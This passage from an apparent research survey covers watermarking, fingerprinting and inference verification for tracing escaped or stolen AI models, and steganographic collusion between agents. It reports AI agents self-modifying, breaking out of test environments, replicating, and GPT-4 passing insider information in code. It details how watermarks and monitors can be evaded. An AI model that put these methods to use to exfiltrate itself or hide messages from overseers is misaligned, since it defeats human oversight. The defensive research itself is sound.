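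The developer still has to choose the score above which a text is flagged. A threshold based only on the unmarked model's writing would be too low. On one model, it flagged 4.7% of human texts, when the target was 1%. So te Lintelo and colleagues calculated thresholds from four kinds of text that should not be flagged: text from the unmarked model, from humans, from another model family, and from a harmlessly retrained version of the same model. They used the highest of the four thresholds.

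### How well the mark holds up

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested eight models from eight developers. With 300 tokens of text and a 1% false positive rate, they detected 92.5% of marked texts on average, and 88.4% for the model with the lowest detection rate. The mark lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 0.4 percentage points on average, with the largest drop, 1.8 points, in coding.

They then tried to remove the mark from two of the models, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table gives the share of texts they could still detect.

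| What happens after the theft | OLMoE | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 steps of training on ordinary text | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Distillation into another model | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Paraphrase of each text by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |

Further training did most of its damage to the mark in the first 500 steps. A thief can also disable experts without knowing which ones carry the mark. Disabling every candidate removed the mark, but it also lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points and roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is. Three methods of finding the marked experts from the weights alone failed.

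Paraphrase is the most damaging change that leaves the model untouched, though the thief has to run every message through a second model.

In the distillation test, the new model had an ordinary design with no experts. It learned to prefer green words in the right contexts from 40,000 passages of the marked model's writing, or about 20 million tokens. This transfer of the mark is useful against a thief who distils a stolen model to disguise it, but it also makes a positive result ambiguous. A company that trained on a large amount of marked text from the web might end up with a marked model without stealing anything.

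None of these tests involved forgery. A fixed green list should be easier to learn from samples than one that depends on context, so a high score may not rule out that someone forged the watermark to implicate the model.

### Other weight watermarks

In an older method, the developer distils a green-list watermark into the model by training all its weights to imitate a sampler that favours green words. In GaussMark, the developer adds small random numbers to some of the weights and records them. To test a text, the developer calculates how much a small increase in each of those weights would raise the probability of the text, multiplies each result by the random number added to that weight, and sums the products. The total tends to be positive if the text came from a model with those random numbers in its weights, and varies around zero by a predictable amount if the text is unrelated.

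The comparison by te Lintelo and colleagues on the same two models favours their own scheme:

| Scheme | Detected at first | Detected after 1,000 training steps | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking of Experts | 91.6–95.3% | 60.4–65.5% | 0.2–0.5 |
| Distilled green list | 85.8–90.1% | 17.2–18.6% | 4.8–5.8 |
| GaussMark | 86.3–88.1% | 37.2–38.5% | 2.9–3.3 |

This is a little unfair to GaussMark, because its designers made it for models without experts and te Lintelo and colleagues had to adapt it. But Xue and colleagues object that GaussMark's test relies on the prompt as well as the text. Someone who finds a suspicious post online will rarely know what prompt produced it.

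Xue and colleagues' own scheme, OpenMark, trains the model and the detector together, so the pattern can shift towards something the model can learn, and the detector looks for what the model actually learned. They also found that retraining erases a mark mainly through the non-green words in the new text, so they train the model in advance to withstand that kind of change. Before further training, OpenMark detected 92% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 70% after 300 steps of further training and 37% after 1,500, compared with 48% and 23% for the best earlier scheme in their tests.

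*OpenStamp* (2026) puts the watermark in the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next word. It reports better resistance to paraphrase and retraining than earlier schemes, but leaves to future work the statistical guarantees for the detector that an investigator would want before accusing anyone.

Weight watermarks can identify a stolen model that someone runs nearly unchanged. They are much less reliable once a thief starts to retrain the model, and none of these schemes has been shown to withstand a long, determined effort to remove the watermark.

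### Fingerprints

In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues compare natural and planted fingerprints for use in lawsuits over stolen models, where a judge can query the suspect model. A natural fingerprint might be an odd string of characters that makes one particular model give a particular answer. The developer doesn't have to prepare it, but anyone who can query the model can find such a string and claim the model as their own. To plant a fingerprint, the developer trains the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt.

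A thief who runs the model can alter its answers before anyone sees them, which defeats any test that looks for an exact match with a planted fingerprint. Proving ownership in public also reveals at least one secret prompt, which the thief can then train the model to forget.

*iSeal* keeps part of the secret outside the model. A separate program, configured by a random key, scrambles ordinary text into what looks like gibberish, and the developer trains the model to recover text from it. Error-correcting codes let the test tolerate altered answers. Xiong and colleagues report that the test recognised all 12 of their models under more than ten kinds of attack, including some that completely defeated earlier fingerprints.

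These results assume that the thief offers the stolen model through a public API, as a business selling access to it would. An escaped copy has no reason to do this. An investigator might email the secret prompt to an agent, but the agent could ignore the message, respond with an action instead of text, or pass the message to another model first. A planted fingerprint is therefore most useful after someone has found the server running the model.

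An investigator can also look for natural fingerprints, which are habits in the copy's ordinary writing. Anthropic mentions that commercial AI detectors rely on habits such as overusing the word "quietly". But an escaped copy shares its habits with every official copy, and probably with models trained on its text, so these habits can suggest which model to investigate but can't show that a copy has escaped.

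### When the thief is already inside

Te Lintelo and colleagues assume that the thief has the marked weights and knows how the scheme works, but has neither the secret seed nor the unmarked version of the model. They concede that someone with both versions could find the marked experts by comparing the two. Their assumption is reasonable for an outside thief who breaks into a server that runs the finished model, but it is harder to defend for a model that copies itself from inside its developer's network.

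The developer can't simply delete the unmarked version, because the detector uses it to calculate how many green words to expect. The seed has to be stored somewhere too. Training also leaves behind many saved versions of a model, and if the developer adds the mark at the end, all the earlier ones are unmarked. An agent that works on training or evaluation may be able to read some of these files. If it copies an unmarked version, there is no mark to detect, but if it can read only the marked version, it copies the mark too.

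Agents increasingly do work that requires access to model weights and training tools. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent was given a routine maintenance task. Without being told to train anything, it retrained the model that powered both the application and future copies of itself, then put the new version into service. The experiment shows that an agent can do this when it has access to weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. It doesn't show that a model could obtain that access at a well-secured company. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A model that copied itself at that stage might do so before its developer had added any identifying mark.

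Developers could make the assumption more realistic by adding the mark early, so that no capable version of the model is unmarked, and by keeping the seed and the clean version on machines that no agent can reach. Detection would then have to run on those machines, but that would be manageable for an investigator with a few suspect texts.

Open-weight models face a related problem. The original versions of the eight models that te Lintelo and colleagues tested are public, so in practice a thief could compare the marked and unmarked versions or download the unmarked one. For an open-weight model, the mark works only if the developer adds it before the first release.

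### Telling an escaped copy from an official one

If a developer uses the same marked weights for its commercial service, all the text the service generates for customers also carries the mark, so finding the mark in a blog post doesn't suggest that the model has escaped.

Using two marks would help, because text from the official service would carry both the weight watermark and a sampler watermark, while text from an escaped copy would carry only the first. The two should be compatible, because a scheme like SynthID-Text preserves the model's probabilities on average, including any tilt towards green words. But customers also paraphrase text, which can remove either mark. At the detection rates already given for paraphrased text (42% for SynthID-Text, 35% to 57% for Watermarking of Experts), and if the two losses were independent, between a fifth and a third of paraphrased official texts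 would keep the weight mark and lose the sampler mark, as text from an escaped copy would. A single text with that combination is therefore weak evidence of an escaped copy, but hundreds of unparaphrased messages from one source, none of which carried the sampler mark, would be much stronger evidence.

The developer could also give each copy of the weights its own mark. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes this for companies that license their models, so that they can trace a leaked copy to a licensee. A developer might use one mark for its public service and another for each internal system. This scheme, too, assumes that the original weights stay secret. An insider who could read two differently marked copies might also learn something about the marks by comparing them.

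A watermark is the clearest evidence when the developer has never released the model. No customer could have generated the text, so finding the watermark on a public website would suggest that the model had leaked, been stolen or escaped, or at least that an employee had posted some of its output without permission.

### Which models can copy themselves?

Research on self-replication gives some idea of which models an investigator might have to look for. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to problems they met. They called this set of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation".

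AISI later divided the problem into 86 smaller tasks in *RepliBench*, a set of tests that covers obtaining money and computers, copying the weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying there. The first five models tested could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. *RepliBench* concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication. According to Air and colleagues, AISI measured a rise in scores from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no model try to replicate of its own accord.

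AISI cautions that the improvement is confined to controlled, simplified environments. A model that fails the separate tasks in AISI's tests probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them.

The newest tests have models attempt all the steps of self-replication in sequence. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. In one test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five attempts (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

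The devices in that test had a maintenance connection with no password, so the result is an upper bound. Reuters likewise notes in *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) that Anthropic had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman don't claim to have a complete rogue replicator, but they expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They estimate that such a replicator would take days to double in number. In October 2026, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, although AI agents had already broken out of their test environments and into other people's systems.

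These results no longer hold back a release as they once might have. Air and colleagues point out that Anthropic's safety policy dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't affect whether a model is released.

The first models to spread this way will probably be small ones with public weights. A watermark in the public release would identify the model, but it would not distinguish a copy that had spread this way from the copies that thousands of people may be running lawfully. A copy of a company's secret model would be easier to recognise, but it would first have to get past the company's security, and it may need expensive hardware to run.

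### How much text would a copy have to write?

An escaped copy doesn't have to write much before a weight watermark becomes detectable. Te Lintelo and colleagues detected between a quarter and a third of marked texts after 50 tokens, about half after 100 and over 90% after 300 (a few paragraphs). If the evidence builds up at a steady rate, the detection score grows with the square root of the text's length, so a copy that scores 5.5 on average after 300 tokens would score about 10 after 1,000.

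An investigator needs much more text if the watermark is damaged. If paraphrase or retraining cut the score to a quarter of its original value, the amount of text needed would rise 16-fold, from 300 tokens to 4,800, which is still only about ten pages.

Even very slow hardware could produce that much text. Saxton reports that Anthropic's researchers connected 15 TV boxes and ran a 26-billion-parameter model on them at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, 300 tokens take about 13 minutes and 4,800 take less than three and a half hours.

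Getting hold of the right text is the harder problem. An escaped copy might mostly write commands, which leave little choice of words and aren't published. The tests by te Lintelo and colleagues used web articles and long answers to questions, so their figures don't carry over to commands. A copy would write ordinary prose if it had to persuade people, for example to earn money or to get through an identity check. Even then, the investigator would have to know which messages came from the same source before pooling them, and the developer would have to run each message through two versions of its model. That is practical for a list of suspicious accounts. Searching the whole internet this way would be expensive and, at a 1% false positive rate, would produce a huge number of false alarms.

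### Signs other than text

Before a copy of a model can write anything, somebody has to move a large file and start a program that can run it. Air and colleagues list the signs these steps leave: large transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors (GPUs), new inference servers (the programs that run a model and answer requests) and network scans. In their experiments, the largest model's files totalled about 119 GB, and making each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Moving that much data within an hour requires an average of at least 264 megabits per second, which a small office would probably notice.

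A data centre might not notice a model copying itself, because moving models around and starting inference servers is routine there. Air and colleagues add that the agents used several transfer tools and set up each copy differently, so it is hard to write one rule that catches them all. They also cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, during which a chain in which each copy makes one successor could go through 240 to 480 generations if it kept finding suitable machines. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do.

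Smaller models are harder to detect. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 GB, the size of a long film. In Zhou and Freeman's work, a model of that size got inference running on eight of nine types of household hardware. A model running on a network of TV boxes would produce no GPU activity in a data centre, and people rarely check TV boxes for inference servers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression also makes the weights of large models easier to steal.

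Despite these gaps, a developer worried about self-exfiltration should put network monitoring ahead of text watermarks. Monitoring can detect the transfer while there may still be time to cut the connection, whereas a watermark can reveal the copy only after it has written something that somebody finds and tests. The watermark is more useful to people outside the company, who can't see its network but may come across the copy's messages.

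If investigators find a machine with the weights still on it, they can compare the file with the developer's own, and an exact match identifies the model without any statistics. If someone has altered the file, a watermark in the weights may still identify it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes one that takes a tenth of a second to compute for a single layer and can survive some retraining. At that speed, a developer could put a different watermark in the copy on every server, and investigators could then trace a recovered file to the server it came from.

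## Checking that an output is what the model should have produced

A developer that monitors its network for large transfers still has to let its model's replies out. An attacker who controls the server could use those replies to leak the model's weights slowly to an accomplice posing as a customer. Rinberg and colleagues, who studied this gap in November 2025, estimate that a large provider sends out roughly 1 TB of text a day.

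The defence Rinberg and colleagues propose is inference verification, the strictest form of provenance. It checks whether a given model, with a given prompt and random seed, would have produced exactly these tokens. A seed is the number from which a sampler computes all its "random" numbers, so the same seed always gives the same ones. Rinberg and colleagues compare the method to a deliberately brittle watermark, where all honest output counts as marked and any tampering breaks the mark.

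### Replaying a reply

Many samplers add a random number to the model's raw score for each candidate token and pick the token with the highest total. This rule is mathematically the same as the one in Aaronson's watermark, with a seed in place of the key. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore compute the one correct token at each position.

The scheme has four steps:

1. A gateway between the server and its customers logs every prompt and reply, along with the seed and the version of the model.
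2. A separate verification server, which the attacker doesn't control, picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and reply, recreates the random numbers from the seed, and works out which token the sampler should have picked at each position.
4. It scores each token in the reply by how likely an honest run would be to produce it, and the security team reviews the worst cases.

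This check takes little compute. The third step is a single pass over the finished text, which uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the text did. The verification server also needs only a small sample of replies. If the attacker tampers with 1% of all replies, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered reply. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one verification GPU would be enough for about 200,000 GPUs serving customers.

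### Why honest runs differ

The fourth step uses a likelihood because two honest runs don't always match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs.

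Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that more than 98% of tokens still match. Where they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible candidates. Their method, Token-DiFR, measures the gap $\Delta$ between the total of the token that should have won and the total of the token in the reply. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give a simple version of the likelihood score that Rinberg and colleagues build on this gap:

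$$s = \ln \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $\sigma$ is the assumed size of the rounding noise. With $\sigma = 1$, a matching token scores −0.69, a near-tie with a gap of 0.1 scores −0.75, and a token with a gap of 5 scores −8.5.

Tokens that score at least −5 count as "safe". A token with a lower score is "suspicious" if it was among the model's top few choices before the sampler added the random numbers, and "dangerous" if it wasn't. Rinberg and colleagues added this second criterion because the score alone is unreliable. About 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, got the lowest possible score.

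### How much can still leak

The security bounds apply to every possible code for hiding information in a reply. If the verification server would accept only $N$ different replies to a prompt, the choice among them can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Suppose a 500-token reply has two acceptable tokens at ten positions and only one at each of the others. There are then $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ acceptable replies, so the choice can carry at most 10 bits.

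This bound holds even if the attacker and the accomplice both know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues prove a tighter bound for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed, provided that the random numbers for each token also depend on the tokens before it. Under that condition, an attacker with limited computing time can't search for replies in which unusually many positions allow more than one token. If about 2% of positions allow two tokens, as their experiments suggest, the tighter bound is about 0.02 bits per token.

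The bounds hold only if the log is complete, the attacker cannot predict which replies the verification server will pick, and the seeds come from a trusted source. An attacker who controlled the seeds could try different ones until an honest reply happened to contain the right message, and the replay would match perfectly. The bounds also don't cover other channels, such as the timing of replies.

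Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they cut the share of traffic an attacker could use to under 0.5%, which slows a leak more than 200-fold. The false positive rate was below 0.01%, or one honest token in 10,000.

If a 1 TB model produces 1,000 GB of replies a day, an attacker who could use all of that traffic would need one day to steal the weights. An attacker limited to 0.5% of that traffic could leak only 5 GB a day, so the theft would take 200 days, or 50 days if the attacker first compressed the weights to a quarter of their original size.

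The factor of 200 somewhat overstates the benefit of verification, because replies that consisted entirely of stolen data would be gibberish, and a much simpler filter would catch them. A free choice from the model's entire vocabulary can encode about 17 bits per token. If the replies had to read normally and could hide only one bit per token, the theft would take about 17 days without verification. It would still take 200 days with verification, which is a slowdown by a factor of about 12.

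### Small leaks

At a rate of one false positive per 10,000 tokens, 250 replies of 280 tokens each would contain about seven. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the rule into a simple alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token. On each of four models, it went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies. It also completely missed one kind of attack, whose tokens were unlikely given the seed but still among the model's top choices, so they counted only as suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens, so these results show only that one simple way of using their scores fails.

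Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1. A reply with a mismatch that rounding rarely causes can raise the measure, and an ordinary reply lowers it or leaves it unchanged. An alarm goes off when the measure reaches 200. The chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and equipment stay similar to those used for calibration.

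The new monitor caught an attacker that didn't know the seed in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. An attacker that knows the seed is harder to catch, because it can limit its tampering to places where rounding might have caused the same mismatch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught this attacker at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught the attacker within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token. Honest runs of that model are noisier, with 1.65% of tokens failing to match, compared with 0.55% for Qwen3-32B.

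Limiting leakage to 0.03 bits per token makes weight theft impractical but leaves plenty of room for leaking secrets and for collusion. At about four bytes of text per token, leaking 1 TB of weights through 1,000 GB of daily traffic would take about three years. A 256-bit encryption key needs only about 8,500 tokens, or 30 replies. Two colluding agents may need only one bit to signal "hold the price" or "lower it", which takes about 33 tokens.

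In the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, the accomplice needs the API to return the model's probabilities as well as its text. Anthropic's API, for example, doesn't return them. The researchers warn that a slower code could work from the text alone.

### Removing the noise

If honest runs matched exactly, an attacker would have no mismatches to hide among. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of the apparent randomness is reproducible. Re-running a model gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, the software, the weights, the way the model was split across GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) were all the same. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

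Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, and logging it means recording one extra number per step. The replay then becomes a pass-or-fail test. The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya built a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor, and it matched the real hardware exactly on the main components of a small model. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, but Cankaya expects adding them to be straightforward.

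Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Emulation would need tens to hundreds of processors running continuously. A large developer could afford this, and perhaps so could inspectors monitoring an agreement between rival states, the use Cankaya has in mind.

Another approach is to make the server's arithmetic independent of its workload. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system with machine-checked proofs that a request gives bit-for-bit identical results whatever else the server is doing. Cankaya reports that an earlier system of this kind lost about 20% of its throughput, but DeepSeek reports negligible overhead for its newer system.

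Rounding noise can also be evidence of where a model is running. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses specially chosen prompts to identify the software and type of GPU behind a model from its replies alone. With the sampler's temperature at zero, it made no errors in distinguishing four inference programs and three hardware devices. A company's model running on equipment the company doesn't use would be a reason to investigate, but the investigator would first have to get the suspect server to answer the prompts.

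### What an exact match can't show

Even a perfect replay can detect only tampering with inference. If the model itself writes something harmful, the trusted copy writes it too, and the outputs match. For example, if someone trained a model to recite parts of its weights in coded form whenever it sees a certain phrase, every reply would pass, because the trusted copy has the same training. An agent that opens its own weight file and copies pieces of it into its messages would also pass. The file's contents are part of the agent's input, so the trusted copy receives them too and produces the same messages.

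Replay detects only some covert collusion. In Denamganaï's simulated market, a seller could signal "hold the price" by starting a message with S. If a corrupted sampler forces the S when the model would have produced something else, replay exposes it. If the model itself produces the S, because of its training or its instructions, replay confirms that the message is genuine. An investigator may be able to read the code in the log if it was in the instructions, but the log won't contain a code the model learned in training.

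The second case seems more likely for collusion between AI agents. An agent has to break into the software that runs it to use the sampler, but it needs only its normal writing ability to write coded messages.

Replay is also of little use for tracing text found on the internet. An escaped copy's prompts and seeds aren't in the developer's log, so the developer has nothing to replay. The developer can use replay to confirm that a message in its own log came from its model and wasn't altered later. If a text carries the developer's weight watermark but matches nothing in the log, an unlogged copy may be running, or a customer may have edited logged output so that it no longer matches.

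### Checks with less access

Replay requires the weights, the seeds and a trustworthy log. There are other methods for people who lack some of these.

| Method | What the checker needs | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with the seed | Weights, prompts, seeds, a trusted log | One pass over a sample of replies | Small leaks that look like rounding noise; anything the model itself chooses to write |
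| Activation fingerprints | Weights, and extra data from the server | Up to about 8 bytes per token | Tampering with the choice of tokens |
| Statistical test of an API | Permission to send questions, and a trusted copy or API for comparison | Repeated queries | Rare substitutions; tampering with single replies |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof from the server | About 15 to 24 milliseconds of computing per token for a 32-billion-parameter model | Anything the model itself chooses to write |

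Activation fingerprints are short summaries of the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. The server sends them with its reply, and the checker compares them with summaries from a trusted copy of the model. *TOPLOC* needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Activation-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues, transmits 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC. It needs two tokens to detect that a server has compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, compared with about 300 for Token-DiFR.

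Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest server could run the correct model over text from any source and send the genuine activations. Activation fingerprints show that the correct model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. They are useful against a provider that saves money by substituting a cheaper model, but not against a thief who runs the correct model and tampers with its sampler.

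Customers of an API usually see only its text, but they can test which model produced it by comparing it with the answers of a trusted copy. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of a model's knowledge, where other models tend to give different answers. In tests on 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and wrongly rejected none of the 16 controls, where no model had been substituted. An investigator could use such a test to check whether a suspicious public service was running a stolen model.

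These tests are weaker if the operator swaps the model for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If the operator diverts 1% of requests, a tester has to send about 300 to have a 95% chance of reaching the other model at least once, and must then recognise its answer. Honest operators can also fail these tests. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that they choose their own temperature settings and hidden instructions, usually without documenting them, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that such choices can change the answers enough to cause false accusations.

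For open-weight models, a customer can get closer to a real replay by setting the temperature to zero. The customer then needs no seed, and the version of *DiFR* presented at ICML works without the provider's cooperation. However, a cheating provider could use the right model for temperature-zero requests and another for everything else.

A server can use a cryptographic proof to show mathematically that it did the computation correctly. A "zero-knowledge" proof also keeps the weights secret, so a regulator or a rival company could check a model that it isn't allowed to see. The main obstacle has been the time needed to compute the proofs. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model with a system called zkLLM, and an estimate of 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. That estimate assumes a separate pass for each token, but a single pass can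 cover a whole text. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, or about 13 minutes for the same reply.

*Sable* itself takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token, partly because it runs on a faster GPU. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 32 billion parameters would take 30 to 50 seconds. Its proofs don't yet hide the weights, but another recent system, FlashProve, does so in a similar time for each parameter in use. Speed still varies enormously between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 525 seconds to prove just 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on 32 processor threads. With the fastest systems, a developer could already give an outsider proofs for a random sample of its replies.

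## Why knowing the author does not reveal a hidden message

A developer can prove that its model wrote a message and still not know what the message means to the agent that receives it. Two colluding agents can hide a coded message in text that is correctly attributed to them, and the developer can't decode it just by knowing who wrote the text.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated this problem with two prisoners who want to plan an escape. A warden reads every letter they exchange, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. The warden knows who wrote each letter and who will receive it, but that knowledge does not reveal the plan.

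Christian Cachin defined in 1998 what makes such a scheme secure. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a letter $x$ when the prisoners have nothing to hide, and $Q(x)$ its probability when they are passing secrets. Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy,

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In that case the letters contain no statistical trace of the secret, and no warden can do better than guess.

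Suppose a writer uses "big" and "large" equally often. Two agents share a secret string of random bits, and the sender uses it to scramble each bit of the message before picking "big" for 0 or "large" for 1. A reader without the string still sees each word half the time, so $D = 0$. If the writer normally uses "big" 70% of the time, the same code lowers that to 50%, and $D$ is about 0.08.

In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) uses Cachin's measure to derive an upper limit on detection. A test with a false positive rate of $\alpha$ can catch at most a share $\alpha + \sqrt{D/2}$ of coded messages. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the limit for the careless code above is about 21% for a single word choice and 65% for ten independent ones, though a real test might do much worse. To keep every test within 5 percentage points of chance, the colluders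 need a total $D$ of no more than 0.005. A patient pair may manage this by sending very little hidden data, but will have trouble if they send a lot.

Human prisoners would struggle to match their own writing habits exactly. Matching is much easier for a language model because it computes the probability of every possible next token. In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues published a scheme for such models that achieves $D = 0$ if the two parties share a key.

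### A watermark is also a hidden message

Sampler watermarks work on the same principle, since only someone with the key can see the pattern. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, describe most watermarking as reliably encoding a single bit, which identifies a text as a language model's work. The developer's sampler puts this bit in the text, and the developer's test detects it. A watermark can also encode a longer message, such as a customer number, and Roger and Greenblatt adapted two watermarking schemes to carry hidden messages in their experiments.

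A watermark detector recovers only the signal that the sampler embedded. Like a replay, it would confirm that the coded "hold the price" remark in Denamganaï's simulated market came from the model, but its message would still reach the partner.

### Why agents might collude in secret

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) analyses when agents have an incentive to coordinate covertly. It defines secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocent. In its model, each agent is rewarded for achieving its main goal and for keeping to the rules. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for trading honestly and 14 for colluding, but loses 6 if the overseer notices the collusion. Its total reward is then 10 for honest trading, 8 for open collusion and 14 for secret collusion. An agent trained to maximise this reward could end up colluding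 in secret even if nobody had given it a wish to deceive. A larger penalty for open collusion wouldn't change that, because it wouldn't apply to collusion the overseer doesn't notice.

The agents still need a code. If they can't discuss one openly, they must either arrive at the same convention independently or draw on something they already share. Motwani and colleagues tested this on the models of the time, so the scores are dated. GPT-4 agreed with a copy of itself on a random whole number about half the time, on a simple encoding scheme 56% of the time, and on a complex one 16% of the time. In group tests, its hidden messages got past an overseer in about 26% of attempts. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and ordinary security would probably contain the risk for the time being. Models have become considerably more capable since then, and *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion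 Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 demonstration that models can carry out secure steganography.

One of the older experiments shows that sending a hidden message can depend on shared knowledge. GPT-4 acted as an investment adviser and had insider information that it was instructed not to reveal. It refused to give a user advice based on this information until the user supplied some shared knowledge that could serve as a codebook and that the overseer seemed to lack. GPT-4 then passed on the information in code.

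The tests with copies suggest that knowing which model wrote a text has a modest use. Two copies learned the same things in training, so they are probably more likely than two unrelated models to settle on the same convention. An investigator who finds that two rival bidders run on the same model has some reason to look more closely, though not a strong one, because a handful of models serve most customers.

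### Rewriting every message

An overseer who can't find a code can still try to destroy it by paraphrasing each message before passing it on. This is the standard defence against steganography between language models. An ideal paraphraser preserves only the meaning of a message, so any information carried by the wording is lost.

Paraphrasing does not remove information carried by the choice of meaning. Motwani and colleagues prove that under ideal paraphrasing, the hidden channel can carry no more bits than the entropy of the meaning. If a seller could plausibly make any of four different remarks about the market, the choice among them can convey up to two bits, and every faithful paraphrase preserves them.

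Roger and Greenblatt had models and programs hide random bits in answers to general questions and mathematics problems, asked GPT-3.5 to reword the answers, and then tried to recover the bits. After paraphrasing, fewer than two bits per answer were almost always recoverable, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, and at four bytes per token, a 256-bit key would need about 21,000 tokens of output, while a one-bit signal to "hold" or "lower" would need about 80.

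The estimate covers only the codes that Roger and Greenblatt could devise, whereas a proof would have to cover every code. It also depends on the paraphraser being too weak to read the hidden message and pass it on, yet good enough to preserve the quality of the answer. Paraphrasing barely affected the mathematics answers but reduced quality on the general questions by 8%. An evaluator has to penalise answers that look suspicious or hard to reword, because a made-up acronym can carry a lot of data past a paraphraser that treats it as real.

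Denamganaï reports that Mathew and colleagues later optimised one-bit codes against paraphrasers and, on the same kind of mathematics problem, could still decode them more than 90% of the time after paraphrasing. This is compatible with the 2023 estimate of at most two bits per answer. But one bit is enough for two sellers to fix a price, so the later result matters more for collusion than for the theft of large files.

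In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) directly compared codes carried by a text's wording with codes carried by its meaning. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a way that secretly indicated the applicant's nationality, which determined the correct decision in their data. In a separate run, the same model had to decide from the summary alone, where guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table gives the share of correct decisions before and after another model reworded the summaries, first with a mild instruction and then with one to disrupt every possible code.

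| What carried the code | Not reworded | Mild rewording | Aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 100% | 96% | 74% |
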